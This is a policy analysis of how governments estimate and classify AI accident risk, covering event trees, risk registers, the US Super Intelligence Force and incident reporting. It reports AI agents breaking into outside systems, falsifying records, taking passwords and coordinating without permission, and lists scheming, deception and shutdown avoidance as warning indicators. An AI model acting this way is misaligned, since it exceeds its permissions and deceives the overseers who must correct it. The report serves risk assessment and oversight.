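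There is also no official limit to compare with the respondents' own. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the risk thresholds for today's defence systems to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, and notes that governments have yet to agree on equivalents for AI. Among the practitioners, 35 per cent set their limit below a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, 12 per cent set it at 20 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name one.

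Some of the survey's questions separate accidents from misuse, though most of these don't cover probability. When respondents ranked AI threats to the United States, 72 per cent put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 39 per cent included people gradually ceding decisions to AI. But among the 42 who answered the questions on nuclear weapons, the main fear was accidental use. Sixty-two per cent put mistaken or ambiguous AI advice in their top three nuclear risks, and the same share included excessive trust in the AI under time pressure. A review that covered only the greatest overall AI threat could miss this concern.

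### Forecasts of accidents alone

"Superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on ordinary questions about world events, tend to give lower estimates of AI risk than AI specialists do. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

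Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates that put the probability of a catastrophe killing about 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The Delphi panel's figures are much higher, but they are for a much lower threshold, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other. The tournament estimates do not include a separate figure for accidents.

Carlsmith's estimate does separate them, because his argument concerns only AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplied:

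0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" multiplies the probabilities of six premises to estimate a roughly 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI systems by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Neither figure includes malfunctions or smaller accidents, and both are one person's judgment. But readers who disagree can see which premise they dispute and how much it matters, since halving the probability of any one premise halves the result.

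### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers extend this calculation in two ways. A **fault tree** starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An **event tree** starts with one failure and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard may hold or fail.

A fault tree for the fictional blackout would start with the region losing power. That would require false data to enter the grid's public feed, the software's input check to miss it, and nobody to be able to stop the shutdown. The data could come from an engineer's test, a broken sensor or a saboteur. If these had yearly chances of 2, 3 and 1 per cent (invented figures) and were independent, the chance of at least one happening in a year would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99), or 5.9 per cent. If the input check missed one case in five, the yearly chance of a blackout would be about 1.2 per cent.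 Requiring an operator's approval would cut this to about 0.12 per cent if the operator caught nine errors in ten.

In this tree, sabotage is one more way for false data to get in, and the same safeguards work against all three.

The next example is an event tree for an accident with an AI agent at a large developer. All the figures are invented. The estimates for each step assume that the steps above it have happened, and the high estimate is ten times the low one.

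| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| During the year, an agent leaves its permitted environment | 10% | 100% |
| It reaches a system that many people depend on | 1% | 10% |
| It does serious damage there | 1% | 10% |
| Nobody stops the damage in time | 5% | 50% |
| All four steps happen | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200 |

Being unsure by a factor of ten about each of the four steps makes the two results differ by a factor of 10,000. The range would be this wide only if the estimates were all too high or all too low together. If the four errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the result would fall within a range of about a factor of 100 roughly nine times in ten. For AI agents, though, the errors are probably correlated, because an agent more capable than the analyst expected would be better at every step.

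The middle of the range is also a poor guide for planning, because a planner who used it would spend too little. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 1 in 20,000. If every point on that scale is equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 1,800, eleven times as high, because the highest values contribute most of the total.

Test results can reduce the uncertainty about some of the steps. For example, Anthropic searched its records and measured how often agents entered real systems, although only in one kind of test. Nobody has similar data on whether a hospital or a grid operator would stop the damage in time.

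Our tree also has no branch for an agent that does harm within its permitted environment, as Replit's agent did, so the true risk could be higher than the top of the range.

The history of nuclear power suggests that fault and event trees can identify a system's weaknesses even when their final probabilities deserve little trust. In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a large study of reactor accidents that relied on these trees. Three years later, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. WASH-1400 had also identified small leaks of cooling water and operator mistakes as important sources of risk, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved both.

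### Scenarios for underwriters

A tree can include only failures that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem in estimating AI risk. When a regulator worries that a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, and the main unknown is how often it will happen. For advanced AI, analysts lack a complete list of the harms whose probability they should estimate. They also tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have happened before, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

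Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened, including their causes and possible countermeasures. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, then work independently of that team to assign a probability and a cost to each story. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again. Each round moves some events from "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed".

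The approach is modelled on a 2024 exercise in which the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate the losses from an imaginary car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, including property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers. The instructions specified the time, the amount of explosive, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction.

The Atlanta exercise supports only the half of the method that estimates losses. Insurers know which buildings they cover near that corner, so they can estimate the loss if the bomb goes off. The instructions did not require them to estimate how likely the bomb was, and for AI accidents likelihood is the harder question. No insurer has a comparable record of which hospitals or power companies would fail if a particular AI model did.

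Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate and their sizes do not depend on how often they happen, the expected loss is the rate multiplied by the length of time and the average loss. Suppose one happens every 50 years on average and costs $50 billion. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, but the chance of seeing none in the first ten years is about 82 per cent (e⁻⁰·²). An insurer who looked only at losses from those ten years would probably conclude that there was no risk.

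Writing scenarios would help with this, but it can cause the opposite error of overestimating a risk. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), people judged a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake to be more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America for any reason. The first cannot be more likely, because the second includes it, but the added detail made the story easier to believe. Underwriters who read a vivid account of an AI disaster could make the same mistake. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because somebody has to put a number on each implausible story. That will work only if vivid detail sways underwriters less than it sways other people.

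A detailed scenario also has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so the underwriters have to decide which range of similar events it represents. That decision could easily change the estimate by a factor of ten.

### What a clean record allows

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how reassuring such a record is. Suppose that each trial has the same chance *p* of disaster and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that is still compatible with the record, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

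(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when *n* is large

This formula gives the earlier limit of about 3 per cent for a hundred incidents without a catastrophe. A developer would need about three million trials without a catastrophe to show that the risk is below one in a million.

Counting years gives much weaker assurance. If agents have been in wide use for two years without a catastrophe, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 78 per cent on the yearly risk. For accidental nuclear war, which has not happened in the 77 years since a second country acquired nuclear weapons, the upper limit is still about 4 per cent a year. The true risks may be far lower than these limits.

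Both assumptions behind the formula fail for AI. Repeated runs of one model on one task are not independent trials, because a flaw in the model affects all of them. The chance of disaster also changes whenever a developer releases a new model or a customer gives an agent more permissions. In AISI's simulated supply-chain test, GPT-5.5 never completed an out-of-scope attack, but GPT-6 Astra did so in more than a quarter of its runs. Someone who had run GPT-5.5 a hundred times without an attack could have put the rate below 3 per cent, which would have been far too low for Astra.

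Old trials are still useful if the assessor can explain why the change does not matter. For example, a million clean runs by an agent that could only read files are evidence of how often it misreads a file, but not of what it will do once it can delete files.

### Whether policy should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not act on such estimates, at least for existential risk. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use the record of similar past events, as insurers do, but nobody agrees on which past events resemble human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but AI has no comparable theory. The third is personal judgment, and they think expressing it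 as a number gives it false precision.

A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimates for rare disasters are accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of a series of disasters whose real chance is 1 in 10,000. Hardly any of them will happen, and under the usual scoring rule the penalty for each one that does not is 0.01², or 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers a hundredfold can therefore still have an excellent score.

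They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that one group's guess about extinction is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense whatever the probability of extinction is.

A national security review has to rank risks anyway, and what officials spend on each risk implies some view of how likely it is. If they refuse to write down a probability, they will still act on one, and nobody will be able to check it.

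A very uncertain estimate can still be enough to make a decision. The hypothetical event tree gave a yearly chance between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 200. A flood that causes the same damage once a century has a yearly chance of about 1 in 100, so it would rank above the AI accident anywhere in that range. But a hazard with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 falls inside the range, so officials should not claim to know whether it is more likely than the AI accident.

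The same test applies to spending. If the accident would cost $10 billion, preventing it is worth $5,000 a year at the low end of the probability range and $50 million a year at the high end. A check of the agent's permissions that costs $3,000 a year and reliably prevents the accident is worthwhile at either end. A programme that costs $100 million a year is not worthwhile at either end, unless it also reduces other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both conclusions, because neither depends on where in the range the probability falls. The dispute concerns measures that cost between $5,000 and $50 million a year.

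For those measures, their objection is strong when the accident is human extinction, because almost every step is a matter of opinion. It is much weaker when the accident is an agent damaging a hospital's records, because developers can count how often agents exceed their permissions and the hospital can test how long it takes to restore the records from a backup.

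## How governments have assessed AI accidents so far

Several governments rank possible national emergencies to decide what to prepare for. They designed their methods before AI agents existed, and AI accidents have no obvious place in those methods. Some governments list AI among slow trends, others leave the assessment to AI companies, and the United States has started a separate review.

### An AI accident in a national risk register

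The 2011 US national risk assessment sorted its 23 events into three groups: natural, technological or accidental, and adversarial. An AI accident would belong in the technological group, since nobody intends it. The only four events in that group were a dam failure, a chemical spill, a radiological release and accidental food contamination. Both kinds of cyberattack were in the adversarial group, along with terrorism. In the first week after the Hugging Face breach, officials using this list would probably have classed the breach as an attack, then moved it to the technological group when OpenAI admitted responsibility.

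Whether an assessment groups AI accidents with hazards or with attacks matters because analysts estimate the likelihood of each differently. Neither method suits an AI agent with almost no track record and no sponsor.

The British government's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, uses a method called the **reasonable worst case**. For each risk, officials describe the worst version they consider plausible, leaving out highly unlikely variants. They then estimate how likely that version is and score its impact from 1 to 5, based on deaths, economic cost, disruption of essential services and other harms. The five likelihood bands are below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and above 25 per cent.

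Excluding highly unlikely scenarios works well for floods, because engineers know roughly how high a river can rise and can agree on which floods are too unlikely to plan for. There is no such agreement about AI accidents. Whoever writes the scenario has to decide whether a permanent loss of control is "highly unlikely" before the scoring begins, and that decision largely determines the result.

The bands are also too coarse at the extremes. The lowest likelihood band includes both a chance of just under 1 in 500 and a chance of 1 in a billion. The top band for deaths starts at about a thousand, so human extinction would score the same as a severe industrial disaster. Between these extremes, uncertainty can make it hard to choose a likelihood band. The event tree in the previous section, which used invented figures, put the yearly chance of an agent accident between 1 in 2 million and 1 in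 200. Over five years, the chance is between 1 in 400,000 and about 2.5 per cent, a range that covers three of the five bands.

The register scores accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over only two, so equally likely events can fall into different likelihood bands. If an AI agent has a 0.4 per cent chance each year of destroying a bank's records, the chance over five years is about 2 per cent, which is in the third band. If officials thought that a hostile state had sent the agent, they would score the same event over two years, at about 0.8 per cent, which is in the second band.

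The register's 2025 edition has no separate entry for an AI accident, but it includes failures of the electricity grid, telephone networks and banking systems. Those entries would apply whether the cause was a storm or a piece of software, so emergency planners may be better prepared for some AI accidents than the list suggests. However, the register scores each failure separately, so it cannot show that a single faulty AI model might cause several of them on the same day.

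AI appears instead in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the British government published in July 2025. Chronic risks are long-term pressures that gradually weaken a country's economy, security or way of life, and they can make sudden emergencies more likely. This category suits the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it is a poor fit for sudden accidents, such as an agent locking administrators out of a hospital's systems in an afternoon.

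### Europe, China and Canada

The European Union's Code of Practice requires AI companies that sign it to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company describes how each harm could come about, tests its model, estimates the risk and compares it with acceptance criteria set in advance. It then sends its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office.

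The Code is unusual among official methods because it covers a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. A company has to consider whether its model tends to deceive people or pursue its own goals, as well as whether it could. AISI tested two models with similar skills and found that they behaved very differently towards outsiders, which suggests that propensities are worth assessing. The Code's weakness is that each company assesses its own models against a standard it wrote.

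The Code also applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover the fictional electricity company's software, which only schedules power stations. The AI Act covers safety components in electricity supply under separate rules for high-risk systems. A cascade through a grid could therefore fall under either of two European regimes, depending on which program started it.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which a national standards committee issued as guidance, grades AI systems rather than events. It gives each system one of five grades, from low risk to extremely severe, based on its capability and on where and how widely people use it. Counting how widely a system is used is an advantage over the British method, because a flaw in a shared model does more damage when more people use it. But the grade reflects how much could go wrong, but not how often, so an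 official could not use it to compare an AI accident with an earthquake. The framework also names preventing loss of control as a principle, so Chinese and Western officials have at least that subject in common.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has published AI national security scenarios. Such scenarios describe several possible futures and what a government would need in each. Because they don't assign probabilities, they can include outcomes for which nobody could defend an estimate, but a finance ministry can't work out from them how much to spend.

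### American plans before the task force

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, was an early attempt to examine whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to an AI emergency. It used three scenarios, of which only the first is an accident: a powerful AI system becomes capable of escaping human control, a foreign actor steals a model, and users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The paper drew on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare without knowing what will happen or when. It is now mostly of historical interest, but its emphasis on detection looks well chosen after the summer of 2026, when neither the victim of an attack nor the developer could at first identify its source.

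Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stricter approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse" incident, including loss of control.

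The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is wider than any discussed earlier. It covers an AI system that acts contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, works beyond its intended scope or subverts attempts to shut it down. Read literally, it includes a chatbot that writes 120 words when a user has asked for 100. The definition is useless as a category of severity because it puts that chatbot together with a takeover. It would make more sense as a trigger for reporting, since small deviations may be the only warning of larger ones, but somebody would then have to sort through an enormous number of reports.

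President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a system counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then submit such models for government review so they can fix any flaws before public release.

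Even a perfect NSA review just before release would come too late for many of the accidents on record. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's agents filed visa forms during another.

The Commerce Department also has a testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer check its work. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer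 to the president might bring the centre more money.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do.

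The 120 days run from the adoption of the task force's charter on 15 October, not from the announcement (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so they end on 12 February 2027.

At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a separate report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. According to Gold, the council will look at three areas: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use technology (which has both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability". The table compares these areas with the accident scenarios discussed so far. The scope of each area will depend on how the council interprets the area's title.

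| Accident scenario | Area most likely to include it | What the council could miss |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into outside systems during a test | Cybersecurity, or model control | Very little |
| False data leads grid software to cut the power | Critical infrastructure | The whole accident, if "protection" means protection from intruders |
| One faulty model fails in many hospitals at once | Critical infrastructure | The connection between hospitals that each look safe |
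| Trading programs drive each other into a crash | Critical infrastructure, which includes banking | Harm that occurs although every program works as intended |
| An AI develops a pathogen that nobody asked for | Biosecurity | The accident, if the council considers only terrorists |
| AI research outpaces its supervisors | Model control | The competition that keeps the company from slowing down |
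| A military AI misreads a radar image | None clearly | Most of it |
| People gradually lose influence to AI | None | All of it |

The review's three areas understandably cover the 2026 incidents well, but this means it is best suited to the kinds of accidents that have already happened. It is weakest on harm in which no model misbehaves.

The task force may also be biased towards threats from adversaries. An intelligence director leads it, and intelligence agencies study rival governments and have no special access to an electricity company's error logs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, describes its purpose as identifying threats and safety risks, "especially those posed by adversaries". However, the voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump in September does cover accidents.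 According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

News coverage up to early December describes the task force's meetings but no findings from its main review or from the council. After a meeting with the accord's signatories on 3 December, the White House did say that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. That may well be right, but a one-line statement doesn't let anyone outside the government judge the evidence or know what would change the conclusion.

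At that meeting each company also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts on the last permitted day will have only six weeks before the task force's 120 days end, so the review will probably have to rely on what the companies already know about themselves.

### Reporting incidents to the government

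Reviewers can count only the accidents they know about. After the visa case became public, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They put Michael in charge of building a system for developers to alert the government to breaches, hacks and other problems. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account relayed by NDTV, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to report a problem.

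On 16 October three federal agencies, including the NSA, published practices for handling incidents during the training of AI models. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these practices are also voluntary, and argues that governments will deal with AI harms more easily if everyone works from the same factual record.

The existing record of AI accidents is poor. Companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. This is the strongest evidence for the criticism that voluntary reporting gives the review too little data. The missing incidents are more likely to be those that embarrass the company or that its monitors cannot see, so analysts cannot correct for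 them by scaling up the reported count, and no other correction exists.

The victims of accidents have information that developers lack. On 12 November the Trump AI task force discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

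Even if Congress renews the law, it will cover only some AI accidents. It applies to unauthorised efforts to harm computer systems, so a hospital could use it to share details of an AI agent that broke into its systems. It would not cover a hospital whose own AI system gave patients the wrong dose, and that hospital's lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing.

### The case against new rules

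The administration's main argument against regulation is competition. Trump says regulation would hold the United States back against China, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by STL.News, that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", but companies have themselves documented the incidents. The competition argument is more serious, because if a less careful country builds the most powerful systems first, American rules will not prevent its accidents.

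The argument is much stronger against licences and research caps, which could delay a new model by months, than against incident reporting, which delays nothing. For a developer, the main drawback of reporting is legal exposure. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents, which gives developers a reason to describe future incidents as vaguely as they can.

Aviation offers some evidence that voluntary reporting works. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a penalty for it. The scheme has produced a large record of near misses. But it works alongside a legal duty to report accidents, and NASA has no power to punish anyone. The federal plan for AI so far includes neither a legal duty to report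 accidents nor a neutral body to receive reports.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a panel of four experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom wants to shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. The European Code allows two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself to outside systems, and ten days for a death.

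Shorter reporting deadlines may achieve less than they appear to, because they are counted from when a company learns of the incident. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and admitted it almost at once, so a 48-hour limit would have made no difference to the preceding nine days. A strict duty to report incidents can even discourage companies from looking for them, unless the law also requires companies to monitor their agents and search old records.

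The panel's other proposals address this more directly. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the panel wants independent testing throughout training and development as well as before release, which would include the stage when most known incidents happened. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. This would give assessors the first official data on a scenario that is otherwise supported almost entirely by argument.

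Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that independent auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, instead of letting the companies choose. Nguyen is also sceptical of companies that define their own safety measures, but he proposes an industry body with wider membership, advised on national security by a government-backed laboratory. This would be quicker to set up because it needs no new law, but the companies being assessed would still have a large say in what is measured.

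Congress could set a national rule on incident reporting. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections, and both parties show signs of support for mandatory incident reports to Congress. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and will have about six weeks to pass such a law before the task force's deadline.

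## Ways to structure a threat assessment

A national security review that covers both power cuts and human extinction needs a way to sort its scenarios. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), existing frameworks sort AI risks by their source, their consequences, the setting in which people use the AI, or the governance they require. The choice of framework matters because reviewers using one can easily miss an accident that would stand out in another.

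### One blackout in six formats

Suppose an electricity company has an AI agent update the software on its protective relays overnight. A relay disconnects a power line when it senses a fault. Some relays can't be updated while their line is carrying power, so the agent first opens the line's circuit breaker. The company allows the agent to open breakers only on backup lines. One night the agent opens breakers on several main lines. The remaining lines overload and disconnect, and the region loses 1,000 megawatts of supply, enough for several hundred thousand homes. Staff restore power in ten hours.

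This invented accident could have happened in at least three ways. The company's records may have been out of date and listed main lines as backups. The records may have been correct, but the agent may have ignored the limit because it could not otherwise finish by morning. Or a saboteur may have changed the records.

| Format | Out-of-date records | Agent ignores the limit | Saboteur changes the records |
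|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Malfunction | Misalignment | Sabotage |
| Sector | Electricity | Electricity | Electricity |
| Severity and persistence | About $100 million, ten hours | The same | The same |
| Context, affordances and permissions | Permission based on wrong records | Agent able to do more than it was permitted to do | Permission based on false records |
| Hazard level of the model | Depends on the model | The same | The same |
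| Indications and warning | No indicator | Possibly goal misgeneralisation | No indicator |

Sorting by **cause** helps most with preventing a repeat. Better records would have prevented only the first version, and preventing the second would require a lock that the agent cannot override. But establishing the cause may take weeks. In November 2026, a run of technical failures halted American air travel and disrupted some of JPMorgan Chase's banking services. The top homeland security official attributed the outages to ageing computers, not cyberattacks, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). An assessor who had to classify each outage on the first day could easily have chosen the wrong cause.

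Some accidents also fit more than one group. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, divides risks into those inherent in AI, those that arise from its application, and secondary risks. The blackout could be an inherent risk, because a model made a bad decision, or an application risk, because it happened in a power grid. The new edition has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, and the framework warns in its preface that dangers in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world.

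Sorting by **sector** shows who has to respond. Grid engineers know which lines to reconnect first, and hospital staff know how long their generators will run. This format can also reveal a lack of staff or money. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer used it when he asked for more resources for CISA to help water systems, hospitals, electric grids and local governments.

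But a sector list might not show that water companies use the same agent. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points to a partial remedy by treating the development of frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector of its own, alongside nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research. The blackout would then belong to two sectors, electricity and AI development, and someone would have to make sure that neither regulator left the investigation to the other.

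Sorting by **severity and persistence** shows how large the accident is. At $10,000 for each megawatt-hour not supplied, losing 1,000 megawatts for 10 hours costs $100 million. On the logarithmic scale that Stix and colleagues devised, the blackout scores 54, which makes it only a Deviation. If staff took 140 hours to restore the power, the cost would reach $1.4 billion and the same mistake would count as loss of control. The format rightly draws attention to the speed of recovery, but it leaves out how close the agent came to opening more breakers and whether it will repeat the mistake.

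Sorting by **deployment context, affordances and permissions** is the most useful format before anything has gone wrong. A reviewer can see that the agent is able to open any breaker but is permitted to open only some, and that only an instruction stops it from opening the rest. The company could remove the extra ability, or require an engineer's approval for a second open line, without knowing whether the model is misaligned.

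The drawback is that somebody has to inspect each installation, and a country with 3,000 electricity companies could have 3,000 different sets of permissions. The format also does not show how often an agent will go wrong, so it can make a reliable agent and an erratic one look equally dangerous.

### Hazard levels for models

A threat assessment can rate each **model** once, which is much less work than inspecting every place that uses it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have American agencies rate models this way. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The proposal does not define any levels, but they would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies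 would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

It borrows from two older scales. The Department of Energy puts a nuclear facility in Category 1 if an uncontrolled release could do significant harm beyond the site, Category 2 if the harm could spread across the site, and Category 3 if it would stay local. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes four biosafety levels for laboratories, the highest for deadly germs that often have no vaccine or treatment.

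Both scales consider the circumstances as well as the substance. A nuclear facility's category depends partly on how much radioactive material the building holds, and a germ may require stricter precautions when researchers grow it than when a clinic tests a blood sample for it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the number of copies running and what their access allows them to do. The agent in the blackout didn't need hacking skills because the company gave it the passwords. A model with a low hazard level could therefore have caused the accident, while one with the highest level could not have caused it from a chat window without access to the grid.

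Hazard levels fit accidents inside AI companies much better. When OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills in July 2026, the danger came largely from the models' abilities, and a rule requiring the test environment to match those abilities might have helped. The proposal would also place federal examiners inside the companies to check safeguards while models are being built.

Developers already use levels of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds as a common element of the twelve companies' policies it compares. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its own capability levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "High" for a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for one that could create new routes. An official cannot simply match one company's levels to another's,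 but a common scale would make this possible. AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group, argues that clear tiers also help the public discuss how much risk is acceptable.

Any such rating would need frequent updating, and a scale that takes six months to write could lack a level it needs by the time it is published. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* notes that OpenAI's own ratings for cyber risk and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risk both rose from low to medium between two models released in 2024.

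### Indicators and warning levels

Intelligence agencies often watch for signs of an attack before they know whether one will come. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this practice, called indications and warning, to loss of control. An **indicator** is a behaviour that would be a sign of danger, and an **indication** is a documented case of it. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal while appearing aligned
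- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people in charge
- deception, which includes leaving out important information
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or concealing errors
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation
- drift, a gradual change in a model's behaviour while it is in use

They then grade the evidence. They write of five warning levels but list six, from 0 to 5.

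| Level | What assessors have observed | Harm among the criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use | No |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | No |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings on one indicator | No |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents across different deployments | No |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm | Yes |
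| 5 | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale | Yes |

Levels 0 to 3 measure how much evidence there is and where it comes from, not how bad an accident would be. A harmless behavior that appears in thousands of deployments could reach Level 3. Only the top two levels include harm among their criteria, so an official who treats the whole scale as a measure of severity, like a hurricane scale, will misread it.

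The Hugging Face breach is hard to assign to a level. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents acted on another company's live servers, which suggests Level 2. The agents also falsified records, took passwords and worked together through an unauthorised message board. These could count as three indicators in one case, which would meet one of the criteria for Level 4. The executive summary does not specify whether Level 4 requires all of its criteria or only one.

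The blackout caused by out-of-date records would not raise the level, because the agent showed none of the seven behaviours. The format is useful in the second version, where the agent ignored its limit. If the company had logged the agent's earlier attempts to open a forbidden breaker, it could have stopped using the agent before anybody lost power.

A review could reasonably use several of these formats, since they serve different decisions. Organizing the assessment by permissions works best for a company that is about to install an agent, by sector for emergency planners, by hazard level for rules about developers, and by indicator for monitoring. A government can't use any of them to judge how much attention an AI accident deserves compared with a hurricane.

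### How RAND compares unlike risks

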